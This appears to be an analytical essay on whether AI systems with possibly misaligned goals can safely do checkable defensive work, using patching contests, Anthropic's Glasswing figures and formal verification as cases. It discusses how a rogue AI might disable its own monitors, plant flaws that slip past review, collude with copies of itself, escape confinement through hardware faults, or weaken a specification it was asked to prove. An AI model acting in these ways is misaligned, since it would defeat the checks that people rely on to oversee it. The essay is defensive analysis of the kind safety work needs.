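# Narrow, checkable defensive tasks and the alignment of AI defenders

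## The claim that AI defenders need only do checkable work

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. This is difficult partly because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. During training, the system produces answers or actions, people or other programs score them, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting system scored well in training, but it may not have the goals its developers intended. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and a rogue AI is a misaligned AI that acts outside human control.

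In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the second half of a podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel pressed the researcher Carl Shulman for a concrete account of how an AI attack could go. Shulman had explained in the first half why an AI might attack at all. It might come out of training wanting high scores for their own sake, or wanting some change in the world that has nothing to do with scores. In both cases it has a reason to behave well while people control its computers, because gradient descent would otherwise change it. That reason disappears once the AI can take over the scoring process. Careless scoring makes the problem worse by training the AI to be honest only where raters would catch a lie. If raters dislike an accurate answer about their religion, or get a statistics puzzle wrong themselves, they reward the AI for telling them what they want to hear.

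Shulman expected the attack to begin with computers. The software that trains an AI, the monitors that watch it and any future lie detector all run on servers, so an AI that breaks into those servers can switch off its own supervision and keep sending favorable reports. His next biggest worries were engineered pathogens, which depend more on knowledge than on large equipment, and robots and automated weapons that people would already have built for other purposes. He put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. Others are less sure the problem is so hard. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledged that ordinary attempts to align early human-level systems "could plausibly produce a misaligned result", but judged that existing techniques could be good enough under ideal circumstances.

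### Why defence by AI looks circular

An attacker of this sort would work faster, and in more copies, than human defenders could match, so the natural response is to use AI defenders as well. But the defenders come out of much the same training as the attacker. Shulman pointed out that several safety schemes, including constitutional AI (Anthropic's method of having an AI judge answers against written principles), rely on the hope that one AI will follow human direction and police the others. If all the AIs would like a takeover, they can act together. Sometimes the AI doing the policing is even the same model as the one being policed. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system at the time of the interview, could both write answers and predict how people would rate them. A reader commenting on *Six thoughts on AI safety* argued more generally that if developers fail to align their systems, different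 systems will be misaligned for the same reason.

So it seems that using AI to guard against misaligned AI requires already knowing how to make an AI trustworthy, which was the original problem. The requirement is not completely circular. Shulman thought that bad motives might develop late, so that people could get a good deal of honest help from earlier, weaker systems. But a defence that relies on this depends on luck about when the motives appear.

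### The way round

Suppose someone asks an AI for the two prime factors of a large number. They can check the answer by multiplying the factors together, so they can trust it whatever the AI's motives are. If protecting the world consisted of work like this, even an AI with bad goals could do it.

A specification is a statement, fixed before the work starts, of what a correct result must satisfy. A checker is the person, test, trial or program that accepts or rejects the result. A task is checkable if it has a specification and a checker that the AI doing the work does not control. An AI is generally aligned if it does what people intend across tasks, including new, open-ended and hard-to-check ones. It is narrowly aligned if it does one kind of task as intended and stays within that task, whatever it would do elsewhere. An AI might write sound patches, the small corrections that close security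 holes in software, but lie if its developers asked what else it had been doing. It would be narrowly aligned for patching but not generally aligned, and the hope is that the lack of general alignment does not matter for patching.

Nobody seems to have made the full argument for this hope. The version here is a reconstruction from the work of three authors, none of whom commits to all of it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith supplied the list of jobs. In 2025 he described ways in which AI labour could harden the world against rogue AI without people first having to make radical progress on alignment by their own efforts:

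- Cybersecurity. AI could make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself out of its servers or to break into other people's, above all if AI labour made it cheap to prove mathematically that code is secure.
- Monitoring for the activity of rogue AIs, and tools that detect and block attempts to manipulate people.
- Countermeasures to particular threats. For biological weapons he named cheap and rapid diagnostics, disease surveillance, protective equipment, faster vaccine development and far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs.
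- Ordinary economic competition, which leaves less money and influence lying about for a rogue AI to pick up. Carlsmith doubted that safety efforts should concentrate here.
- Enforcement: monitoring built into chips, inspections that governments can trust, cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects and, at the extreme, military force, which he singled out as one of the most frightening uses.

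Carlsmith also hoped AI would help with judging risks and, most of all, with alignment research. He did not claim that all of this work is checkable. His main worries were that people would fail to evaluate it, that the AIs would sabotage it selectively, and that doing it would give the AIs dangerous opportunities.

The optimism about checking comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in practical research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who denies that people could check the AI work that would matter most. The remark is weaker support than its wording suggests, because Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without argument and that this one is not part of his central hopes for alignment.

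When Patel asked what partial alignment would look like, Shulman imagined an AI whose preferences about the future differ from those of its users, but which has a strong aversion to, say, lying. He observed that law and everyday morality rely on prohibitions of this kind because it is fairly easy to see whether somebody lied, stole or threw a punch, and very hard to see whether their actions will make society better in the long run. Partial alignment is close to narrow alignment, but it differs in that the prohibition would apply across all the AI's tasks, while the patch-writing AI described above has no such aversion. Partial alignment would therefore be harder for developers to achieve than what the checkable-work claim requires, but it would also be more useful to them.

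### Five premises

Put together, the claim runs as follows:

1. Defence divides into tasks, each with a specification.
2. People, or tools they already trust, can check the results.
3. Developers can get an AI that is not generally aligned to do these tasks well and to stay within them.
4. A result that passes its check is safe to use.
5. Enough such results, arriving in time, would protect people.

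All five conditions have to hold. A defender could have excellent tests for every patch and still lose because the patches came too late, or because the AI used its access to the code for something else.

There is some reason to think that large projects can be divided into smaller tasks. Christiano expected early powerful systems to learn on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in big collaborative projects, at first with many humans involved. But the items on Carlsmith's list are not all equally checkable. A vaccine is a product that can be tested against a requirement, while monitoring for rogue AI is ongoing work, and what to look for changes whenever the opponent changes its methods. Somebody also has to choose the tasks and combine the results, and it is unclear what specification that work would have to meet. If an AI divides up the project, the hard part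 of the problem may just move to checking how it did so.

Shulman essentially agreed with Christiano about checking. He told Patel that people can confirm more than they can do, and can sometimes confirm success without understanding it at all. In his example, experimenters give an AI the keyboard of a computer with no network connection and challenge it to break the machine's security and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, the AI succeeded, even if no human can work out how. This works because the outcome is visible and the experimenters chose it in advance. Much useful work has no outcome like this. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith ranks research by how well people can evaluate it. Tasks measured by whether a number goes up are the easiest to evaluate, followed by ordinary empirical science and then conceptual work. The checker also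 has to stay out of the AI's reach, because passing a test is not evidence of success if the AI has broken into the server that runs it.

Getting good work out of an untrustworthy AI involves both getting it to try hard and keeping it confined. Shulman was fairly confident about effort, because gradient descent pushes the AI to do better wherever humans evaluate its output. He thought it relatively unlikely, though worth testing, that an AI could systematically hide its abilities while developers rewarded it for using them. Confinement is harder. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* gives the example of an AI restricted to answering yes or no. The AI might arrange for certain instructions to run on certain processors at certain moments, exploiting a hardware fault to alter another program's memory. It could then do far more than answer yes or no, and inspecting its answers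 would not reveal this.

Shulman proposed random inspection as a remedy. He told Patel that if people read a thousand random lines of the code that AIs write and train the AIs on what they find, the AIs must behave almost every time a human looks, and the correction reaches every copy in the next generation. Human policing has no equivalent, because catching one burglar does not change the others. The argument works for common misbehaviour but is much weaker for rare sabotage. If one line in a million is sabotaged, a random sample of a thousand lines has about a one in a thousand chance of including it. Shulman also suggested using many smaller models on separate pieces of a problem, because each would find it harder to build a serious cyberweapon alongside its assigned work. He accepted that this would slow the work.

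Even if the AI stays within its task, its result can pass the check and still do harm. The prime-factor example is misleading here because its specification covers everything the user wants. Almost any other task has a specification gap, a difference between what the specification says and what people want. A worker can produce a result that falls into this gap by accident or, if hostile, on purpose. A planted flaw is a defect that somebody deliberately puts into a result and designs to pass the check. Patel reminded Shulman of Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, who showed how one person with the tools of his day could give himself a secret way into Unix machines. The trick was in the compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into instructions for the machine, so a reviewer could have read all of the login program's code and found nothing wrong.

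Whether enough good results would arrive in time depends on things outside any single task. Christiano and Carlsmith both reject the idea that safety requires one dramatic act, and expect it to build up from many modest improvements, which suits a defence made of small checked pieces. But there may not be enough time to make them. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AIs are capable enough to strengthen the world's defences a great deal but cannot yet overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. He thinks it is unclear whether such a period will exist or last long enough to use. Slow checking would also use up some of that period.

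### Four questions for any defensive role

The premises are too general to accept or reject for every job at once, since they might hold for a role in vaccine design but not for one in network defence. Four questions help determine whether they hold for a particular job.

One test of whether a defensive task is checkable is whether people can write down its goal beforehand. "Close this security hole and keep the program working" is at least a start on a specification, whereas "Stop anything suspicious on this network" leaves the AI to decide what counts as suspicious as it goes. The second goal therefore relies on the AI's judgment, which people do not trust.

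*Can a checker outside the AI's control judge the work, and at what cost and delay?* An automated test may produce a result in minutes for almost nothing, while a clinical trial can take years and need thousands of volunteers. Both are real checks, but only the automated test is fast enough to be much use against an attack already under way.

A check can confirm that a defensive task succeeded without showing that it did no harm. A vaccine trial that counted infections but ignored side effects would show that the vaccine works, but not whether anyone should take it. Similarly, a test showing that a patch closes one hole does not show that the patch opens no others. This matters most when an AI might plant flaws, because a saboteur wants its work to pass whatever test the checker runs.

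People can undo some wrongly accepted results but not others. After a bad software update, an operator can often restore the earlier version if someone notices before an intruder exploits the flaw. But nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread, and if a faulty change lets a rogue AI copy itself to machines elsewhere, restoring the old software will not remove the copies.

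## Patching software and the AI Cyber Challenge

Software patching is the strongest case for the claim that AI defenders need only do checkable work. A patch is a short piece of text, people can test it on a machine that the AI never touches, and it does no harm until somebody installs it (though installing updates on machines that have to keep running is a harder problem). One flaw from a public list kept by Anthropic (2026) can illustrate the procedure. Anthropic's models found that OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, copied text from a profile file into a space of 32 bytes without checking that the text would fit. Dealing with a flaw like this takes six steps:

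1. Find the flaw. An AI can do this by reading the code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes.
2. Produce an input that triggers it. For OpenSC this would be a profile file with an entry that is too long.
3. Write a patch, such as a line of code that rejects long entries.
4. Rebuild the program and run the triggering input again.
5. Run the project's own tests, which its developers wrote to confirm that ordinary features work.
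6. Have a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, read the patch and decide whether to merge it into the official version.

The triggering input is a very good check on the first step. An AI that claims to have found a flaw may be mistaken or lying, but if the input crashes the program on somebody else's computer, there is a flaw. As with Shulman's blue banana, nobody needs to understand how the AI found the flaw.

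Rerunning the input after the patch is a much narrower check, showing only that this input no longer causes this crash. Users want the flaw to be gone and everything else to work as before, but the project's tests cover only the behavior that some developer thought to test. The maintainer's review is supposed to cover the specification gap between what these checks show and what users want.

### The contest

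The largest public trial of this procedure was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *SoK*. Some of them belonged to finalist teams, including the winning one, and others worked for the organisers, so they had the full competition database but were not independent of the competition.

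Forty-two teams entered the AI Cyber Challenge, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist's system had to find and patch flaws for about 143 hours, with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The teams could not touch their systems once these were running (*PatchIsland*, 2026). The organisers inserted 63 flaws into 24 real open-source projects. They made most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones but changing them so that a language model could not have memorised the answer. Some tasks covered a project's whole code, and others covered only a proposed change to it.

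A correct patch earned three to six points and a triggering input only one or two, with faster submissions earning more. In the semifinal, each team needed its own triggering input before it could score for a patch. For the final, the organisers instead tested every patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams. This is a stronger check because a patch that blocks one route to a flaw may leave another open. They also examined the submitted patches by hand after the contest.

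According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the inserted flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per competition task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had inserted and supplied patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

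Sources give different success rates. Some say the teams found 77% of the inserted flaws and patched 61%, while others give 86% and 68%. Both versions count 54 flaws found and 43 patched, but the lower percentages are out of 70 inserted flaws, the number DARPA first reported, and the higher ones are out of 63, the corrected number. The corrected announcement wrongly describes 68% as the share of the *identified* flaws that the teams patched. The 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 that the teams identified.

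A correct patch cost much more than $152. Based on the spending and accuracy figures that Zhang and colleagues report, the seven teams together spent about $355,000 and submitted roughly a hundred correct patches, many of them for the same flaws. That is about $3,600 per correct patch, including the cost of finding the flaw. This is still not expensive, given that companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw.

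These results are good evidence that an AI system can do defensive work without anyone having to trust it, since the scoring did not depend on whether the systems were aligned. However, the total of 43 combines the work of seven systems, and the best, Team Atlanta's, submitted only about 31 correct patches. Reliability mattered more than skill. Zhang and colleagues found that simple tools could handle around half of the inserted flaws, and that several systems broke down partway through. Two probably stalled on the network-analysis program Wireshark, which filled about a terabyte of disk space when compiled.

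### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 flaws to two simpler tools: Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal program that searches the code and writes a patch. For each flaw, each tool received the crash report and an input that triggered the flaw, and had three runs with up to three patches per run. Automatic checks tested whether the patched program built, whether the input still crashed it, and whether the project's tests passed. Two security experts then examined the patches that passed these checks.

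Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but the experts rejected its patches for 20 of these (38%). MultiRetrieval's patches passed for 57 flaws, and the experts rejected its patches for 26 of these (46%). These rejections lowered Claude Code's success rate from 84% to 52% of all the flaws, and MultiRetrieval's from 90% to 49%. MultiRetrieval did better on the automatic checks but slightly worse in the experts' judgment, so the checks would not have been a reliable way to choose between the two tools.

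Most of the errors would be familiar to any programmer. Some patches suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, for example by limiting the number of times an endless loop could run. Others fixed only the code path that the triggering input took and left other paths to the bug open. A few changed the program's behaviour in ways that no test covered. For example, a patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along edges. One patch made part of an encryption program's encoding code unreachable, and another introduced a memory leak.

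It is not surprising that tests missed these errors. In the contest's patching task, according to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), a system could run a script to check its patch, but the script gave no further guidance about what the code was supposed to do. Even without a bad motive, a tool that keeps rewriting a patch until the script accepts it will sometimes stop at one that passes the check but is still wrong.

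The finalists' own systems mostly did better. Team Atlanta got 84% of its patches right, and Trail of Bits, which came second, got 79%. Two others got only 32% and 23% right, largely because they submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two tasks. The scoring did little to discourage this. A team lost only 6% of its score on a task if half of its submissions were wrong, and the team with 32% accuracy still came third. Such scoring may suit a contest, but it would be a poor way to train or select an AI whose patches went straight into use.

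All these tools used models that are now old. Zhang and colleagues ran their two tools on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, because they wanted a model that the finalists could have used. Newer models are much better at finding and repairing flaws, so neither 38% nor 46% is a reliable estimate of the current error rate. I expect the rate has fallen a good deal.

The cost of checking may have fallen less. Running Claude Code on all the flaws cost about $120 and running MultiRetrieval about $222, while the expert review took one person-week for each. Experts could recognise a bad patch when they studied it, which supports in one respect Christiano's view that verification is much easier than generation, but verification was far more expensive.

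### Whether maintainers can keep up

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies use its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source projects, and publishes a running count of the results. The figures from Anthropic for 2 November 2026 were:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
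| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The rows are not strictly a sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went directly to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported, up from 97 of 1,596 on 22 May (figures quoted in Openwall, 2026). Between the two dates they patched a little over three a day. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more, although many of the reports may not need a patch.

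In May, Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to triage reports (sort the real and serious ones from the rest), pass them on, and design and deploy patches. According to a repost of the same update at longform.social, some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had released a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort the results themselves. The company had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk.

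Critics doubt that a lack of people is the whole explanation. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic had not released enough detail to explain why. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck went through the public ledger in November and found only 217 flaws marked as fixed, compared with Anthropic's count of 629. Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since September, only 15 of them fixes. Many entries were duplicates, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms that the company lowered three of its totals in November for this reason.

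The share of findings judged to be real also depends on who checks them. The security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they count a flaw as real even if the software's maintainer would see no reason to fix it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 of them by early November. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he judged that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities. Curl is only one project, and Stenberg is not hostile to AI reports in general. In April he was pleased with how many good reports curl was receiving, almost all of which people had prepared with AI help.

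Most of the Glasswing figures concern reports of flaws, so they don't directly test AI patches. Perhaps the backlog would shrink if each report came with a fix. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft first reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, which spares maintainers a lot of sorting. Anthropic says many Glasswing companies already have the model write patches. But a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept a patch. Phil Estes, an Amazon engineer interviewed in Higgins's *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, thought that getting a fix into the original project was harder than creating or testing it.

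Few people are available to do this. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. The AI Cyber Challenge included libxml2, which many programs use to read structured files. Its maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, stepped down the month after the final, having worked for years for little income.

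Overloaded reviewers will look for ways to save time. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, in which about a quarter of maintainers had no check on AI-assisted code. Three in four used AI tools to help vet submissions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. This is a sensible way to catch honest mistakes, but if the worry is a misaligned AI, the maintainer is relying on one AI to check another, which checkable work was meant to avoid.

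In the last row of the table, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched if a patch has landed since the report. Experts may not have re-examined that patch, as they did for Zhang and colleagues, and users may not have installed it.

### One thousand patches

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 patches for important software, each with a 2% chance of carrying a planted flaw, and review catches 90% of planted flaws. These numbers are invented, but the catch rate is generous by the contest's standards. About 20 patches would carry a planted flaw, and review would miss about two of them. Each patch has a 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%, chance of carrying a planted flaw that review misses. The chance that none of the 1,000 patches has such a flaw is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, so the chance that review misses at least one is about 86%.

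Two flaws in a thousand patches seems to me an excellent result against ordinary criminals. The software was full of flaws, and the AI has removed hundreds of them. A criminal has to search for the remaining flaws like everyone else, and there are now fewer to find.

The reply is much weaker when the AI that wrote the patches might also be the attacker. Accidental flaws can be anywhere, most are useless to an attacker, and usually nobody knows they exist. A rogue AI would know about any flaw it planted and would have put it somewhere useful. Two such flaws in the right programs could be more useful to it than the hundreds of accidental ones its patches removed.

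The 90% catch rate would also be hard to trust. People would normally estimate it by giving reviewers a set of known errors and counting how many they found. But a saboteur picks errors that it expects the reviewers to miss, so their success with accidental errors is weak evidence of how well they would catch sabotage.

However, if review catches 90% of planted flaws, it catches about 18 of the 20, which should alert people that something is wrong long before the thousandth patch. A careful saboteur would have to plant far fewer, and a single planted flaw would have only a 10% chance of getting through. I think this is the best argument for optimism about patching, but it needs reviewers to tell sabotage from incompetence. Even the two leading systems in the contest got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong, and nobody suspected them of sabotage. At those rates, 1,000 patches would contain some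 160 to 210 honest errors, and 18 more bad patches might not stand out. More accurate AI systems would help, because with fewer honest errors each bad patch would look more suspicious.

The human precedent is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that much of the Linux world relies on. XZ was another of the projects in the contest. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for about two years, became one of its maintainers, and in early 2024 released versions containing a secret way into other people's machines. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins had become slightly slow.

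Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that the malicious releases came from an account the project already trusted. Many projects have responded to large numbers of poor AI submissions by restricting what strangers can send, and GitHub now lets maintainers accept proposed changes only from people they have added as collaborators. These limits reduce poor submissions, but they would not have stopped Jia Tan. An AI that had written hundreds of good patches would be in a similar position. Its record would show that it could write good patches, but we would expect the same record from a capable saboteur waiting for the right moment.

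XZ is a single case, and it ended fairly well because Freund caught the backdoor before most Linux systems had adopted the affected versions. But he caught it partly by luck, and the attacker had spent about two years on one project. An AI working on hundreds of projects at once would not have to wait that long for an attack to succeed.

### Making the review stricter

The simplest improvement is to add reviewers. If three reviewers each catch 90% of planted flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, only one planted flaw in a thousand gets past all of them, and the chance of any slipping through in 1,000 patches falls from 86% to about 2%. But their mistakes are likely to be related, because a flaw that fooled one competent reviewer is probably subtle and so more likely to fool the next. If the second and third reviewers each catch only half of what got past the reviewers before them, the chance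 of any flaw slipping through is still 39%.

AI reviewers would be plentiful, but they have a severe form of this problem. Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws, and if the model is misaligned, one copy may deliberately let the other's flaw through. It would be better to use models from different companies and to give the checker an incentive to find flaws. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests could have the systems attack one another's patches. Each flaw found would come with an input that triggers it, which people can run themselves, so they do not have to trust the attacker either. But a report of no flaws does not prove that a patch is sound, because the reviewer may have found one and kept quiet.

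Small patches are easier to review. DARPA notes that four teams in the contest produced one-line patches, which a maintainer can examine closely. Only one team scored with a patch of more than 300 lines. However, a size limit would rule out some good fixes and might encourage bad ones. Several of the wrong patches in Zhang and colleagues' study changed the code where the crash appeared without fixing the underlying fault, and a strict limit would increase the incentive to do this. Dividing a large change into small pieces does not help much if nobody reviews how the pieces work together.

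Stricter tests seem to catch more accidental errors. The more accurate teams in the contest tested their patches against several triggering inputs, fuzzed the program again after patching it, or had a language model criticise the patch. Shellphish, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, submitted no wrong patches. But it submitted only 11 patches, compared with Team Atlanta's 37, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its perfect record is partly due to strict filtering and to which flaws it attempted. When a strict test rejects a good patch, the flaw also stays open for longer. More fuzzing may reveal a patch that still crashes, but it will not reveal one that lets the wrong person log in unless somebody has written down who is allowed to. A mathematical proof could cover every input, while fuzzing only samples them, but a proof would also need those rules written down first.

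## Software with machine-checked proofs

Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification on every possible input, not just the tested ones. A program's instructions determine what it does with any input, so "this program never writes past the end of its 32-byte buffer" is a mathematical statement that someone can prove or refute.

People first write the specification in a formal language. An AI then writes the program and a proof, which is a series of small steps that each follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finally, a program called a proof checker goes through the steps and accepts or rejects the proof. This checking is mechanical, even when finding the proof took great ingenuity.

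Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Let x and y each be true or false, and suppose an AI claims that no choice of values meets all four of these requirements:

1. x or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

The proof has two steps. If x is false, requirement 1 makes y true, which breaks requirement 2, so x must be true. But if x is true, requirement 3 makes y true, which breaks requirement 4. Each step names the requirements it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search. In a real security analysis, the requirements might describe an attack, and the proof would show that the attack is impossible.

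If the steps of a proof are valid, its conclusion is true no matter who wrote it. The author's motives therefore matter much less than they do when a person reviews a patch. Jia Tan's good record on XZ, for example, would not have affected the result of a proof check.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The proof is very short, and the checker would correctly accept it.

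The missing condition is that the output must contain the same items as the input, each appearing equally often in both. If the specification only required every number in the input to appear in the output and vice versa, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still meet it.

For a list of numbers, the two conditions together leave only one correct output. But if the program sorts customer records by age, customers of the same age can come in any order, and a hostile program could use that order to encode a message. The specification also doesn't limit how long the program takes or forbid it from sending a copy of the list somewhere else.

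Similar gaps occur in practice. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a sample of their formal specifications and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost a condition in automatic translation, and others were already incomplete when people wrote them. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One program passed every proof even though its key derivation, which computes secret keys, had parts in the wrong order. Another, an encoder for encryption meant to resist quantum computers, worked for only one set of parameters. Catching defects like these required weaker checks, such as known test cases, trials against other people's software and human review of the specifications.

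These gaps were accidental, but a hostile AI could look for similar ones deliberately. It would still have fewer ways to hide a flaw than it has with tests, which miss any flaw that doesn't show up on the inputs tested. A flaw can get past a proof only if the specification allows it. If the specification forbids writing past the end of the 32 bytes, the AI cannot plant that flaw anywhere in the program.

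### What people still have to trust

The specification is the hardest part to secure, because people have to write a new one for almost every program. In Philipp's system, AI agents write all the code and proofs, and people review only the specifications. The system then freezes each specification so that the agents cannot weaken it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, describes a model doing something similar in *Vitalik* (2026). He had asked it to prove one statement, and it replaced the statement with an easier one. Philipp acknowledges that freezing does not help if the specification was wrong to begin with.

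Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean check every step of a proof with a small core program. Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, turns the program and its specification into questions for a solver called z3, whose answers it accepts. Anyone can inspect a counterexample that z3 finds, but when z3 answers that none exists, there is nothing to inspect. Philipp therefore made z3 produce a proof with each such answer and had separate, verified programs check it. All 3,726 answers that Verus needed for 20 Rust packages passed. The project also found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, and some of these solvers had reported that solvable problems had no solution.

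Mistakes can also occur outside the proof. When Philipp's system deliberately altered one of its own checkers by swapping two exit commands, the altered program still passed verification and then printed "verified" every time it rejected something. The project has since brought those commands under the proof. In later trials with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the surrounding tools, which protect the specifications and look for cheating, let attacks through in six places. Philipp fixed these too. However, the tools run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that set out to disable them might succeed. A defender that expected hostile agents would need to run them elsewhere. (Whether a much more capable AI could exploit an error in the proof checker itself is part of the later dispute over checked work.)

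A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly, which is the assumption Ken Thompson exploited. Even a verified compiler can fail. In a 2011 study that Buterin cites, CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would catch such numbers. In *evm-smith*, leonardoalt avoided using a compiler by having an AI write 86 bytes of low-level Ethereum code directly, along with a Lean proof that the program can always pay back the money it holds.

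The hardware must carry out instructions as documented, without leaking secrets. Buterin notes that someone a few metres from a device can sometimes recover its secret key by measuring fluctuations in its electrical signals over hundreds of thousands of encryptions. People can try to prove that a design resists such attacks, but first they have to model what the attacker can measure.

A proof also has to describe the environment the software runs in. For an Ethereum program, this is the virtual machine, the system that executes its instructions. Nethermind reports in *a trustworthy formal model of evm yul in lean* that its model of this machine passed 22,330 of 22,332 official tests. Proofs built on the model therefore depend on ordinary testing. In *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, Hirai (2026) recommends programming languages that take a few pages to describe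 rather than tens of thousands, so that people can compare the formal definitions with what they know.

Many programs rely on the same proof checker, compiler and processor, so it is worth putting a lot of effort into getting them right once. Most specifications aren't shared by many programs, so the effort of getting each one right benefits fewer of them.

### What AI systems can verify

The best-known human achievement in this field is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls memory and decides which programs can communicate). Klein and colleagues described its proof in *seL4* (2009). The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof ran to some 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and libraries. Klein and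 colleagues stated that they had assumed the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

Few organisations can spend five times as much on proving a program as on writing it. According to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), verified software has remained rare mainly because people have to write the proofs by hand. If AI can write the proofs, much of that cost goes away.

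In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues measured how well language models could write programs with machine-checked proofs. They collected 12,504 formal specifications, most of them for a single function, and asked models to supply both the program and the proof. Their software checked for known ways of cheating, ran the verification tool and returned any error messages to the model, which usually had five attempts. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use a solver to fill in much of the proof, while Lean requires the author to spell out more of the steps. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, success rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

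Whole projects are harder, because a change to one function can break proofs elsewhere. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 Lean projects built from real software, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. A project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification. The best agent solved 27 projects (63%) and proved nothing on the hardest. Ten projects remained unsolved by every agent, whether or not the agents had a finished program to start from. The agents tended to work on each specification separately, but they needed to build a library of intermediate results that many proofs could share.

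In *Vero*, language models helped draft the specifications, and people reviewed every one. The agents could then object to a specification by proving that no program could satisfy it, or that the supplied reference program did not. This exposed several errors that the human reviewers had missed, but it can only expose specifications that are too strict or that contradict the reference program. A saboteur would want a specification that is too weak, like the first one for sorting, and agents cannot object to such a specification in this way because a correct program satisfies it too.

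AI has helped with larger proofs when an expert was in charge. Lean (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that use references to data unsafely. The project produced 39,000 lines of machine-checked proof in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

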